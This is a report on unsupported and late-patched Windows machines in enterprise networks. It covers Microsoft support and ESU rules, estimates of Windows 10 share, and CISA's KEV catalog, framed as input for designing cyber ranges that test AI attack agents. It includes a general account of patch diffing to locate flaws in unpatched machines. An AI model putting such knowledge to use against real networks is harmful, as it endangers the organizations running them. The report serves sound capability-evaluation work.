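# Unsupported Windows and slow patching in enterprise networks, and what they mean for tests of AI attackers

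## How Windows loses support and how a security fix reaches a machine

Companies, hospitals and public bodies do much of their daily work on Windows computers. Microsoft releases fixes for Windows security flaws every month, but many machines miss them. Microsoft stops issuing free fixes for each version some years after its release, and organizations often keep using the version anyway. When fixes are available, organizations may install them weeks or months late. In both cases, an attacker can break in using a method that is already public.

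Developers and government institutes often use a cyber range, a simulated network for training or for testing attackers, to measure how well an AI agent (a model that runs commands and tools by itself over many steps) can attack a network. If every computer in the range has the latest fixes and the computers in real organizations do not, the test may understate what the agent could do on real networks. The size of the error depends on how out of date those networks are.

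### One flaw, from report to restart

In an invented example, a researcher finds in August 2026 that the Windows file-sharing service copies incoming messages into memory without checking their length. An overlong message overwrites neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one makes the computer run the sender's commands. The researcher reports the flaw privately to Microsoft, which gives it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that vendors, scanning tools and security agencies all use for the same vulnerability.

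Microsoft's engineers then write a patch, a set of corrected files. The company releases most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday, and the patch for the invented flaw comes out on 10 November 2026 together with the CVE entry. That day is the disclosure, when the public learns of the flaw. If attackers had used the flaw before a patch existed, it would have been a zero-day. A week later somebody posts an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. Because the flaw is already public and has a patch, this is a known exploit. Most CVEs are never used in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists those that have been in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

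A patch does not protect a computer until it is installed. In a large organization, administrators usually test an update and then send it out in stages. *When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates* (Leznek, 2024) describes Microsoft's main channels: Windows Server Update Services, which runs on the organization's own servers, and the cloud services Intune and Windows Autopatch. Autopatch can automate the whole process. Most Windows updates also need a restart before the corrected files take effect, and administrators are often reluctant to restart a busy server. To reduce the need for restarts, Microsoft offers hotpatching on some editions, which applies the fix directly to running processes, according to Microsoft's *Windows Server 2022 hotpatch update support extended through October 2027* (2026).

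Patch latency is the time from a stated starting event to installation, so it depends on which event is chosen. Suppose a scanner first detects the invented flaw on a server on 20 November and an administrator installs the fix on 10 December. The latency is 20 days from detection but 30 days from the flaw's disclosure on 10 November.

An organization's fleet is all the computers and network devices it runs. A vulnerability instance is one CVE on one machine, so if the invented flaw is on 400 machines, the fleet has 400 instances of that CVE. An administrator who patches 390 of the machines has closed 97.5% of the instances, but an attacker who can reach one of the other ten still gets in.

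### What attackers learn from a patch

Anyone can download a Windows update, including people who want to attack machines that don't have it. They can compare the corrected files with the old ones to find out what Microsoft changed, a technique known as patch diffing. The ilsoftware.it article *Windows 11 24H2 finisce oggi* (2026) briefly describes the technique.

For the invented flaw, the attacker would compare the file-sharing component from the October update with the same component from the November update. Both are machine code, without the programmers' comments or names, but comparison tools can match the functions in the two files by their structure and list the ones that differ. In the November version, one function has a few new instructions that compare the length of a message with a limit and reject anything longer. This would show the attacker where the flaw is and what kind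 of message triggers it. The attacker would then send such a message to an unpatched computer in a laboratory, watch it crash, and try to work out how to turn the crash into control of the computer.

That last stage can still be hard. Windows has protections that make memory errors difficult to exploit reliably, and a monthly update changes many components at once, so the relevant change may take time to find. But the attacker has skipped the search for the flaw itself, which is often the slowest part. Microsoft can hardly avoid giving attackers this help, since withholding the patch would leave every customer exposed. Publishing it helps organizations that install it quickly, while most of the added risk falls on those that install it late.

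Versions of Windows that no longer receive fixes share a good deal of code with newer ones, so an attacker can check whether a flaw that Microsoft has repaired in a supported version also exists in an older one. If it does, the attacker can use the patch as a guide to a flaw that will stay unfixed in the old version. According to ilsoftware.it, the risk builds up as new flaws turn out to affect old components, and a PC does not become vulnerable to every attack on the day support ends. Antivirus software may block some attacks, but it cannot remove the flaw.

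### Microsoft's support rules

End of support is the date after which a vendor stops issuing free security fixes for a product. Microsoft sets these dates under two policies. Under the Fixed Policy, which covers Windows Server, the end date is known when the product comes out. Microsoft promises long-term releases of Windows Server at least ten years of support, five mainstream and then five extended. Security updates are free through both phases, so end of support comes only when extended support ends. Mainstream support for Windows Server 2022 ended on 13 October 2026, but according to Microsoft's *60-Day Reminder* (2026), the product will receive free monthly security updates until 14 October 2031.

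Windows 11 falls under the Modern Policy, which offers continuous servicing to customers who keep moving to newer versions. Each yearly version receives updates for 24 months in the Home and Pro editions and 36 months in Enterprise and Education. Version 24H2 stopped receiving updates on 13 October 2026 in Home and Pro, but Enterprise and Education continue to receive them until 12 October 2027, according to Microsoft's *90-Day Reminder* (2026). An inventory that lists only "Windows 11 24H2" is therefore not enough to tell whether a machine still gets fixes. The shorter period mainly affects households and small firms without central administration, which mostly use Home and Pro, according to Centrum.cz's *Windows 11 ve verzi 24H2 už v edicích Home a Pro záplaty*.

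The date Windows 10 loses support also depends on the edition. Its final ordinary version, 22H2, reached end of support on 14 October 2025 in all the usual home, business and school editions. Microsoft also sells long-term servicing editions, first called LTSB and later LTSC, for special-purpose devices whose owners want the software to change as little as possible. Existing LTSC releases keep their own schedules, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10, version 22H2 end of support date updated*. Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016 got its last free update on 13 October 2026, a year after ordinary Windows 10.

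Each LTSB release has its own end date, so the year in its name matters. LTSB 2015 got its last update in October 2025, together with ordinary Windows 10, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 has reached end of support* (2025). Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* gives 13 October 2026 as the end date for LTSB 2016.

### Extended Security Updates

After end of support, Microsoft may continue security fixes for a limited time through its Extended Security Updates (ESU) program, which it describes as a "last resort" for servers. ESU covers only flaws that Microsoft rates critical or important, so a machine with every ESU update can still have lower-rated flaws that Microsoft won't fix. The program includes no new features or general technical support. It also doesn't cover every program on the machine. On Windows Server 2012 R2, for example, Microsoft's Edge browser stopped at version 109.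 According to Microsoft's *Windows Server 2012 R2*, fixes for that version ended on 10 October 2023, three years before the last ESU update for the server itself.

Microsoft charges organizations $61 per device for the first year of ESU for Windows 10, $122 for the second and $244 for the third and last, or $427 in all. Leznek gives a lower first-year price of $45 for devices managed through Intune or Autopatch. Organizations that enroll late also pay for the years they missed, so one that enrolled 1,000 PCs at the standard price in December 2026, during the second year, would owe $183,000. Windows 10 virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud get the updates at no extra charge. A PC must run version 22H2 to install the updates, so one on an older version has to be upgraded first.

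The extra year of Windows 10 support reported in June 2026 is for personal devices, and almost no PC in an enterprise fleet qualifies. Microsoft extended its consumer program to 12 October 2027, and people can enrol by syncing their PC settings, redeeming 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points or paying $30, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year* (2026) reports. Windows Latest's *Windows 10 support quietly extended until Oct 2027* (2026) says the offer excludes computers that belong to a work domain or that an organization manages centrally.

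Terms for the 2016 products are somewhat harsher. LTSB 2016 has the same $61 starting price and yearly doubling, and Microsoft offers up to three years of ESU for it and for Windows Server 2016. Organizations can buy the server updates on a pay-as-you-go basis through Azure Arc, a service for managing machines outside Microsoft's cloud, according to Petri's *Microsoft Makes Azure Arc-Enabled ESUs for Windows Server 2016 Generally Available*. Organizations used to get ESU free by moving a server into Azure. That no longer works for the 2016 products because Microsoft now applies one list price everywhere, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows and Windows Server 2016*.

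Windows Server 2012 R2 has run out of road. Its third and last ESU year ended on 13 October 2026, inside Azure and outside it, and Windows Forum's *Windows Server 2012 R2 ESU Ends* (2026) reports that Microsoft deactivated the Azure Arc licences the next day. These are the positions in December 2026:

| Product | End of support | Fixes after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 10, version 22H2 | 14 October 2025 | ESU to October 2028 for organizations, to 12 October 2027 for personal devices |
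| Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016 | 13 October 2026 | ESU for up to three years |
| Windows 11, version 24H2, Home and Pro | 13 October 2026 | Microsoft recommends moving to version 25H2 |
| Windows Server 2012 R2 | 10 October 2023 | ESU ended on 13 October 2026 |
| Windows Server 2016 | 12 January 2027 | ESU for up to three years |

### Four conditions of a machine

These rules distinguish four conditions that people often confuse. The invented file-sharing flaw, which Microsoft patched on 10 November, illustrates the differences. Suppose the flaw exists in every version of Windows in use and an attacker tries the public exploit in mid-December 2026.

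A Windows Server 2022 machine with the December update is supported and patched. The exploit fails there, although a zero-day might still succeed.

A Windows Server 2016 machine that last installed updates in September is still supported, but it lacks the fixes released since then. Those fixes are free and available, but until someone installs them, attackers can exploit the flaws they repair. A report that counts only machines past their end-of-support date would miss this server.

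Windows 10 22H2 reached end of support in 2025, but an Enterprise laptop running it in its second paid year of Extended Security Updates (ESU) is still eligible for fixes to flaws that Microsoft rates critical or important. It would therefore be wrong to count the laptop as defenceless, though it can fall behind like any other if nobody installs the fixes.

From here on, "unsupported" means only that a machine is past end of support and has no Extended Security Updates (ESU). A Windows Server 2012 R2 machine that runs an old accounting program is an example. The exploit works on it, and faster patching would not help because Microsoft has no patch to offer. The owner can upgrade the server or cut it off from the rest of the network. The same machine may still have had paid cover on 12 October, and it became unsupported without any change to the machine itself.

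The neglected 2016 server and the unsupported 2012 R2 server are much the same to an attacker, because the exploit works on both. They differ in how they can be fixed and how they are counted. Estimates of how many enterprise machines are past their end date leave out supported machines that are behind on patches, and may include machines with ESU that are fully up to date.

Whether a known exploit works therefore depends on the network's patch state, meaning which fixes each machine has at a given moment. The designers of a cyber range choose its patch state, whereas in a real fleet it results from years of purchases, postponed restarts and expired licences. This raises the questions of how often known exploits still work in real fleets and what a fully patched test network leaves out.

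## How many enterprise machines run unsupported Windows

Microsoft reports a total of 1.6 billion active PCs but does not publish how many run each version of Windows (Windows Latest, 2026). The most useful recent estimate for businesses comes from Lansweeper, whose software lists the devices on its customers' networks. In July 2026, nine months after free support for Windows 10 ended, Lansweeper found it on 16.9% of its customers' Windows PCs.

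Some of those PCs had Extended Security Updates (ESU) or ran a long-term edition that Microsoft still supported, so fewer than 16.9% were unsupported. It is also unclear how closely Lansweeper's customers resemble other organizations. Other companies counted different machines in different ways, and the shares published around the October 2025 deadline varied by more than a factor of two.

### Three ways of counting

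StatCounter, a web analytics company, runs code on a large number of websites and records which operating system each visitor's browser reports. Xataka's *Microsoft duplicará el precio de las actualizaciones para algunos usuarios* (2026) describes the results as estimates from web traffic, not a census of installed computers. A PC used for browsing all day counts for more than one that opens a page a week, and a server or cash register that never visits a website isn't counted. StatCounter also combines home and work computers in the same total. Windows 10 and Windows 11 are hard to tell apart because browsers on both give the same version number in their standard identification text, and a website has to request further details that some browsers don't supply. Windows Latest distrusts the data because it sometimes shows Windows 7 or 8.1 suddenly gaining share.

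Inventory and management software reads the Windows version from the machine itself, which is far more reliable. But an organization that pays for software to track or patch its computers probably looks after them better than one that doesn't, so its counts are likely to make businesses in general look more up to date than they are. The counts also leave out machines the software can't reach, including old ones that administrators have forgotten.

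The vendors' definitions can also be loose. An early Lansweeper report on Windows 11 covered 30 million "Windows PCs", but more than 10% of them ran Windows Server, and Techzine complained that the company had not explained why. TechRadar's *Barely anyone has upgraded to Windows 11, survey claims* reports that another early Lansweeper sample mixed business and home networks. Comparisons between Lansweeper's older and newer figures therefore need some care.

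Surveys of administrators can cover equipment that scanning software doesn't reach, such as the computers that run a production line. But administrators often estimate their answers, and the results usually give a share of organizations, which can't be converted into a share of machines. For example, the research firm Omdia found that roughly two-thirds of enterprises had finished moving to Windows 11 by the October 2025 deadline. If all the enterprises had the same number of PCs and the remaining third had moved half of theirs, about 17% of the PCs would still have run Windows 10. If the remaining third had moved none, about 33% would have.

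### Why the counts disagreed in October 2025

Published estimates of Windows 10's share around the deadline ran from 26% to nearly 60%. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) puts it in the low-to-mid 40s among Lansweeper's customers. Action1, which sells patching software, put it at 26% (Moody, 2025, *Windows 10 End of Life*). Shortly before the deadline, ControlUp, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers, found that half of business-managed Windows devices had not yet switched to Windows 11 (TechRadar, *Millions of Windows 10 business devices haven't been updated to Windows 11*). SecurityWeek collected three more estimates on the day support ended (*Windows 10 Still on Over 40% of Devices*, 2025).

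| Who counted | Which machines | Share on Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| StatCounter, September 2025 | Desktop web traffic worldwide, home and work | just over 40% |
| Lansweeper, October 2025 | Windows machines at customer sites | low-to-mid 40s |
| Action1, October 2025 | Managed computers in the US, EU and Australia | 26% |
| ControlUp, before the deadline | Over one million business devices | about 50% |
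| TeamViewer, 2025 | Computers that recently received remote support | over 40% |
| Kaspersky, 2025 | Customers' computers | 53% overall, nearly 60% in companies |

StatCounter's and Lansweeper's figures are close, probably partly by coincidence, because the two companies measured different populations. Home users have been slow to leave Windows 10. In January 2026, the security firm ESET estimated that 48% of PCs in German private households, about 21 million machines, still ran it (Windows Latest, 2026). A worldwide figure based on web traffic, which mixes homes with offices, can therefore be higher than the share in offices alone.

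Even StatCounter's figures for the month are uncertain. SecurityWeek reported just over 40% for Windows 10 and nearly half for Windows 11, which leaves about a tenth of desktops on older systems. A year later, CNews' *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11* (2026) gave 43.78% and 52.9% for the same month, which leaves about 3%. StatCounter may have reassigned some traffic it first attributed to Windows 7.

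Action1's 26% is the low outlier among the business figures. Moody gets it by subtracting Windows 11's 74% from 100%, so it would include any older versions, and the true Windows 10 share could be lower but not higher. The trend looks steady: Windows 11 rose from 46% in October 2024 to 74% a year later, and Windows 10 fell from 36% to 26% in the last three months. The most likely reason the figure is so low is that Action1's customers had already chosen a tool for keeping computers up to date. They probably include many small firms, because the first 200 computers are free, but small firms tend to upgrade late, which would raise the Windows 10 share.

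Migration to Windows 11 also varies by region. In ControlUp's data, 70% of business devices in Europe had moved, compared with 43% in the Americas. Kaspersky is a Russian company, and Windows 10 remains unusually common in Russia, where StatCounter put its share at 54.19% in September 2026, according to CNews. That may help explain why Kaspersky's corporate figure is so high.

The six figures describe different populations, so averaging them would not give a better estimate. In October 2025, a Western organization that tracked its computers with commercial software typically had a quarter to a half of them on Windows 10.

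### Lansweeper's figures for July 2026

Lansweeper's July figures come from what Libeer calls a subset of millions of devices at tens of thousands of active customer sites. Windows 11 ran on 78.8% of Windows devices and Windows 10 on 16.9%. Libeer also says 18.7% ran a version past its end date, a group that includes Windows 7, 8.1 and XP. If all these percentages are of the same devices, the versions older than Windows 10 account for 1.8 percentage points of that 18.7%.

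Those very old versions have become much rarer. In 2022 Lansweeper found Windows 7 on 4.70% of machines and Windows XP on 1.71%, according to ITPro's *Windows 11 has fewer users than both Windows 7 and Windows XP*. The sample may have changed in between, so the size of the drop is less certain than the drop itself.

Computer Weekly (2026) misreported the July figures, putting Windows 10 at almost 22%. The writer may have subtracted 78.8% from 100% and treated the remainder as Windows 10, or used the 21.4% share for small and medium-sized businesses.

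Large organizations had a lower share of Windows 10 devices, 16.6%. The overall figure of 16.9% is so close to this that smaller businesses can make up only about 6% of the devices, assuming the two groups cover the whole sample. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects large organizations and probably understates how common Windows 10 is in small firms. ControlUp had found the opposite pattern before the deadline, when organizations that managed more than 10,000 Windows devices were only 42% of the way through their migrations. Large organizations may have started late and then moved quickly.

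Healthcare and pharmaceuticals had the highest share of PCs still running Windows 10, at 23.0%, compared with 22.7% in consumer goods and retail and 18.0% in manufacturing. Technology, telecoms and logistics had the lowest shares, at about 11% or 12%.

Windows 10's share of the sample fell from around 43% in October 2025 to about 18.6% in June 2026, or about three points a month, and then dropped another 1.7 points by the July count. Libeer writes that migration has "slowed to a crawl", but the figures in the post don't quite support this. Even at July's slower pace, Windows 10 would be gone from the sample within a year. One month is also too little data to tell whether migration has slowed, especially if the set of customer sites changed between the two counts.

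### What the CVE counts measure

The average Windows 10 device in the July data had 1,903 active CVEs, and the average Windows 11 device had 652. These are what the previous section called vulnerability instances per machine. Libeer reports that 66.6% of the Windows 10 CVEs were rated high or critical, which is about 1,270 per device, and that attackers were known to have exploited 2.4%, or about 46 per device. The exploited share was roughly 1.7 times that on Windows 11, which implies about 1.4% there, or nine per device.

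Lost support may not explain the whole difference between 1,903 and 652. Windows 11 machines still get fixes, yet they had hundreds of known flaws each. Most of those flaws must have available fixes that nobody had installed, either for Windows or for other programs on the machine. The Windows 10 machines surely have a similar backlog, and losing support can account only for the flaws beyond it.

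A rough check suggests that the Windows 10 backlog was larger. Microsoft fixed 173 vulnerabilities in its October 2025 release, according to Moody, and eight more monthly releases followed before the month of Lansweeper's post. If each had fixed as many flaws as October's, all of them affecting Windows 10, an unsupported machine would have gained 1,384 CVEs, about 500 fewer than the average. Monthly totals vary a good deal, and many of Microsoft's fixes are for products other than Windows, so the real shortfall could be smaller or much larger.

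The PCs still on Windows 10 were therefore probably behind on patches before October 2025, which makes sense if the same organizations postpone both upgrades and updates. If they were behind, moving such a PC to Windows 11 would not by itself bring it down to 652.

A few machines with extreme counts can also skew the average. A PC left unused since 2021 and switched on for the scan could have several thousand open CVEs, while a well-maintained Windows 10 PC with ESU might have fewer than a typical Windows 11 PC. Lansweeper has not published the median or the distribution, either of which would give a better idea of what an attacker would find on an ordinary machine.

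### How many of the Windows 10 machines still got fixes

Microsoft released a security update on 14 July 2026 for Windows 10 machines with ESU and for the long-term 2021 edition, as *July 14, 2026—KB5099539* (2026) shows. Libeer's claim, in a post published that day, that every remaining Windows 10 device is collecting flaws "that will never see an official fix" is therefore too strong. Libeer later mentions in the post that long-term editions keep their own support dates. The 1,903 average also covers machines with ESU, according to HWSW's *A Windows 10 marad, a kockázatok nőnek* (2026).

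The 16.9% is therefore an upper bound on unsupported Windows 10 in the sample. To correct it, one needs the share of Windows 10 machines that were covered:

unsupported share = Windows 10 share × (1 − share with ESU − share on a supported long-term edition)

Libeer's post gives neither of the last two shares. The only published figure for ESU is second-hand. ThreatCluster's *Windows 10 Devices Face Heightened Security Risks with High CVE Count* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of an article on the site Fudzilla, reports that 14% of Windows 10 devices have the extended updates applied.

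If, for example, 14% of the Windows 10 machines had ESU and none ran a supported long-term edition, the unsupported share would be 16.9% × 0.86, or 14.5% of Windows PCs. This is a small correction of 2.4 points.

Windows Latest instead took the 14% as a share of all PCs. On that reading, nearly all of the 16.9% were receiving ESU patches, and only about 3% of PCs were running unsupported Windows 10 (the article gives "roughly 2%"). The two readings give estimates of the unsupported share that differ by a factor of five.

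The smaller correction fits the CVE counts better. Suppose a Windows 10 PC with ESU patches had about as many open CVEs as a Windows 11 PC, 652. If 14 of the 16.9 points had been covered, the uncovered machines would have needed about 7,900 CVEs each to bring the Windows 10 average to 1,903. If only 14% of the Windows 10 machines had been covered, the others would have needed about 2,100 each, which is much more plausible.

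This figure does not yet account for Windows 10 machines running supported long-term editions. These editions run on special-purpose devices, many of which are in hospitals, shops and factories, where Windows 10 is most common. For every 10% of Windows 10 machines that run a supported long-term edition, the unsupported share would fall by another 1.7 percentage points. If 15% do, which is only a guess, the share would be 12.0%. A reasonable estimate for Lansweeper's sample in July 2026 seems to be 12% to 14.5%, plus nearly two points for Windows 7, 8.1 and XP.

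The 14% also includes only machines with the extended updates installed. A PC whose owner had paid for ESU but never installed the updates would therefore count as unsupported in this estimate, even though fixes for it exist.

The difference between 3% and 14.5% matters when designing a test network. If unsupported machines were scattered at random, a network of 20 PCs would have a 56% chance of containing none at the lower share but only a 4% chance at the higher one. In practice they cluster, because some organizations finish migrating when others have barely started. More networks than this calculation suggests will therefore have none, and some will have dozens.

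### The claim that two in five machines are out of support or nearly so

In July 2026, 18.7% of the Windows machines in Lansweeper's data were out of support and another 22.2% were due to join them within six months, for a total of 40.9%, according to Help Net Security's *The Windows 10 hangover is becoming a security problem* (2026). Libeer attributes the increase to the end of the consumer ESU program on 12 October 2027, when the Windows 10 PCs it protects will "roll straight into the unsupported count".

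This explanation doesn't work. October 2027 was 15 months away, not six, and the consumer program excludes most business PCs, as Libeer notes in the same post. Lansweeper had also already included the Windows 10 machines in the 18.7%, so they could not add to the unsupported count again. There would have been too few of them anyway, since all the Windows 10 machines came to 16.9%.

Several Windows products reach the end of support between mid-July 2026 and mid-January 2027. Home and Pro editions of Windows 11 24H2 stopped getting updates in October. Enterprise and Education editions of the previous version, 23H2, followed in November, at the end of the 36 months for which Microsoft supports them. Windows Server 2016 and Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 lose support in January, according to TecnoAndroid's *Windows Server 2016, stop agli aggiornamenti dal 13 gennaio 2027* (2026).

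Only Windows 11 had enough machines to account for most of the 22.2%. About 28% of the Windows 11 devices would have had to run one of the two expiring versions, which is quite plausible, since 24H2 was less than two years old and smaller organizations often use the Pro edition. Windows Server 2016 could have contributed if Lansweeper included servers in the total. Windows 11 24H2 is the probable explanation, but Lansweeper has not published a breakdown by version and edition that would confirm it. The software may also have applied the Home and Pro end-of-support date to every edition of 24H2, in which case the 22.2% would include Enterprise machines that still get fixes.

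If Windows 11 does explain the jump, the 40.9% combines PCs in two very different situations. A PC on Windows 11 24H2 can normally move to a newer version through a free update, much like any other large update, and Microsoft recommends version 26H2, according to TecnoAndroid. If a PC was still on Windows 10 in mid-2026, there was usually a reason it had not been upgraded. The 40.9% is not a reliable forecast of the share of machines that would be unsupported in January 2027.

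### Figures since September 2026

Nobody appears to have published a new inventory of business PCs since the first year of paid ESU ended on 13 October 2026. The Dutch article *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (November 2026) reviewed the first year without support but still relied on Lansweeper's July data for business machines. So it isn't known how many organizations paid the doubled price for a second year, how many replaced their PCs and how many let their coverage lapse.

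The newer numbers all come from broader or less relevant populations. Windows 10's share of the world's Windows desktop traffic was 27.77% in September 2026, down from 43.78% a year earlier, according to StatCounter figures reported by CNews. The Dutch article puts the share in the Netherlands at just over a fifth. Among users of the gaming service Steam, whose home PCs are a poor guide to office machines, Windows 10's share fell from 23.61% in September to 21.11% in October. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) attributes much of that change to who chose to take part in the survey.

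StatCounter's series also fits badly with Lansweeper's. *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027* (Sims, 2026) gives StatCounter's desktop share for Windows 11 as 72.57% in February 2026, and Libeer also cites a StatCounter figure above 70% for that month. In September it was 71.5%. On these figures, almost nobody moved to Windows 11 for seven months, while Windows 10 continued to decline among Lansweeper's customers. TechRadar's *Microsoft says it will give some slow Windows users* (2026), also citing StatCounter, gives Windows 10 a share of 36% in February. The two February shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be right. A change of a few points in web statistics is not good evidence that companies have done anything.

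HP's chief financial officer told investors in May 2026 that roughly 30% of the company's installed base still ran Windows 10, according to Windows Latest. The figure is for households as well as businesses, and HP has a commercial interest in selling the owners new PCs. Still, the figure is close to StatCounter's and well above Lansweeper's.

The number of machines still on Windows 10 will probably shrink slowly while paid fixes are available, as it did for Windows 7. Windows 7 had 24.9% of installations when it lost support in 2020 and still had 9.6% at the end of its third year of paid Extended Security Updates (ESU), according to TechRadar's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (2026). Two months later, its share was 3.7%. If organizations treat Windows 10 the same way, many machines will keep running it until October 2028, and those covered by ESU will have fixes available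 until then.

### Servers

Figures for desktops are a poor guide to how many servers run unsupported Windows. A single unsupported server can matter more to an attacker than several unsupported laptops, because it may hold a company's files or manage everyone's passwords, and many other machines connect to it all day.

The available measurements are old. Shortly before Windows Server 2012 lost free support in October 2023, Lansweeper employee Esben_D wrote on the company's forum that the change would affect over 20% of Windows servers.

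Paid fixes for those servers have since ended too, and nobody has published a count of how many are still running. If their share had fallen at the same rate as Windows 7's did over its three ESU years, about 8% of Windows servers would still run the 2012 versions. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the Windows 7 data cover desktops and come from web traffic. Servers usually stay in use longer than desktops, which would make the share higher, but companies have also moved many services to the cloud since 2023 and switched off the old servers, which would make it lower.

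Windows Server 2016 is the next version to lose support, in January 2027. Organizations that were slow to replace Server 2012, the previous generation, may well be slow again. But without a current count of Server 2016 installations, nobody outside Microsoft can say how many machines will be affected.

### Industrial and medical equipment

Old Windows versions stay in use longest on computers that control physical equipment, known as operational technology (OT). The operator of a packaging line or a chemical plant buys the computer along with the machinery and expects both to run for decades. TXOne, which sells security products for industrial systems, surveyed European operators in 2026. Libeer reports that six in ten organizations said old Windows versions made up at least half of their OT environment, and that 43% had had a security incident on those systems in the past year.

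The survey counts organizations, but we can use it to estimate a rough minimum for the average share of OT on old versions. If 60% of the organizations had at least half of their OT on old versions, the average across all organizations was at least 30%, even if the other 40% had none. That is about twice the unsupported share in Lansweeper's general sample. The comparison is loose because the respondents were estimating and "legacy" may include versions that still have paid or long-term support. TXOne also has an interest in the result. Still, few people who have worked on a factory floor would be surprised to find a third of its Windows machines on old versions.

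There is no comparable count for medical equipment. Lansweeper's 23.0% for healthcare and pharmaceuticals combines reception PCs and laptops with the computers attached to scanners and laboratory instruments, and the two groups may differ greatly. Estimates of how many healthcare machines have outdated hardware also vary. ControlUp found in 2025 that 19% of healthcare devices would need replacing to run Windows 11, but in Lansweeper's 2026 data this was true of only 1.1% of healthcare's remaining Windows 10 machines. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in which machines the companies looked at or how they tested the hardware than from hospitals replacing many PCs in the intervening year.

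Inventory software probably misses some of this equipment. Hospitals and factories often do not scan sensitive devices, because an unexpected network message can make an old controller stop. They may also put these devices on a separate network that the scanning tools cannot reach.

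## Which vulnerabilities are known to be exploited, and how soon

The average Windows 10 machine in Lansweeper's data had 1,903 flaws, of which attackers were known to have used only about 46. An organization that can't patch everything at once needs a record of which flaws attackers use so that it can patch those first. The best-known record is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In February 2026 it held 1,517 of the 315,354 CVEs, or about one in 200.

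CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in 2021 to tell federal agencies what to patch first. Companies don't have to follow it, but many use it for the same purpose.

### How a flaw gets into the catalog

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out the three tests the agency applies to a flaw. The flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in a real attack, and there must be a clear action the owner can take, usually installing the vendor's update.

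CISA counts attempted attacks as exploitation even if they fail, including attempts against machines that weren't vulnerable and against honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers set up to attract and record attacks. It doesn't count scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack is possible. A flaw can therefore have a working exploit on a public website for years and stay out of CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities because nobody has reported an attack.

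Most of the evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw comes from security vendors, researchers and partner governments. CISA's analysts also search public reports every day and subscribe to commercial services that record honeypot attacks. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalog, the agency accepts the affected vendor's statement that a flaw is being exploited, but it checks the original source behind news stories, academic papers and other companies' press releases. If the analysts still have doubts, they leave the flaw out and keep an internal note. Once they accept the evidence, CISA adds the flaw within 24 hours. Outsiders can't always check these decisions. SecurityWeek noticed that some entries had no public report of an attack, although CISA confirmed to the publication that attackers had exploited every one.

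Entries in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* are short. The one for CVE-2016-3309, a flaw in the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system), names the vendor and product, briefly describes the flaw, gives the class of programming error and records that ransomware groups have used it. CISA added the flaw on 15 March 2022 and required federal agencies to apply the vendor's updates by 5 April. The entry doesn't give the date of the first known attack, the evidence for it or the number of victims.

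Some studies use the listing date in place of the missing attack date. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measured the delay between a CVE's publication and its listing by CISA. Rapid7 reports in an infographic that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, and presents the figures as evidence that "time to exploitation is shrinking". They may be, but the delay also includes the time it took somebody to notice the attack, report it and convince CISA, so faster reporting would produce the same trend.

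The mean is far above the median because CISA lists some flaws long after their publication. In March 2022, for example, it added a 2009 flaw in an Adobe product. CISA accepts old flaws, and flaws in products past end of support, because it doesn't assume that organizations have patched or retired all their old systems. This policy seems sensible given the counts in the previous section.

Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed, high-severity flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That doubling is plausible, but the infographic's claim of twentyfold growth since 2022 is harder to believe. It relies on a count of only seven for all of 2022, and CISA had already listed seven exploited CVEs with 2022 numbers by 7 March of that year. Rapid7 probably missed many of the earlier cases or counted them more narrowly.

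### What absence from the catalog means

On its BOD 22-01 page, CISA gives a much higher estimate than the catalog's one in 200, stating that attackers have exploited "less than 4%" of all CVEs. That is only an upper limit, but if the true share were 3%, attackers would have exploited about 9,500 CVEs, more than six times the number in the catalog.

Some of the gap comes from the catalog's admission rules, which exclude exploited flaws that have no CVE number or for which CISA can't yet recommend a clear remedy. The catalog also misses attacks that went undetected or unreported. The security company VulnCheck keeps a larger list of exploited vulnerabilities, so a flaw can be missing from CISA's catalog even when evidence of attacks is available elsewhere. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, criticizes CISA's guidance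 to agencies for not covering flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't listed yet.

Most flaws missing from CISA's catalog have probably never been used in a real attack, so an administrator with limited time is right to patch the listed ones first. But the catalog records past attacks, so a flaw's absence is weak evidence about what an attacker could do. An attacker who finds an unpatched machine and a public exploit for it can use that exploit even if nobody has done so before.

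CISA doesn't require public exploit code to list a flaw in the KEV catalog, so the only working exploit for a listed flaw may belong to one government's hackers. Identifying the flaws an AI agent could exploit with public tools would require a list of public exploits, which only partly overlaps with the catalog.

### The mean time-to-exploit of minus seven days

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a flaw's disclosure, or from the release of its patch, to the first known attack that uses it. Google, whose Mandiant business investigates break-ins for clients, estimated that the mean fell to minus seven days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). This figure counts from the patch's release, so a flaw that attackers used ten days before its patch contributes minus ten. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off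 access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, which credits the series to Google's threat intelligence group.

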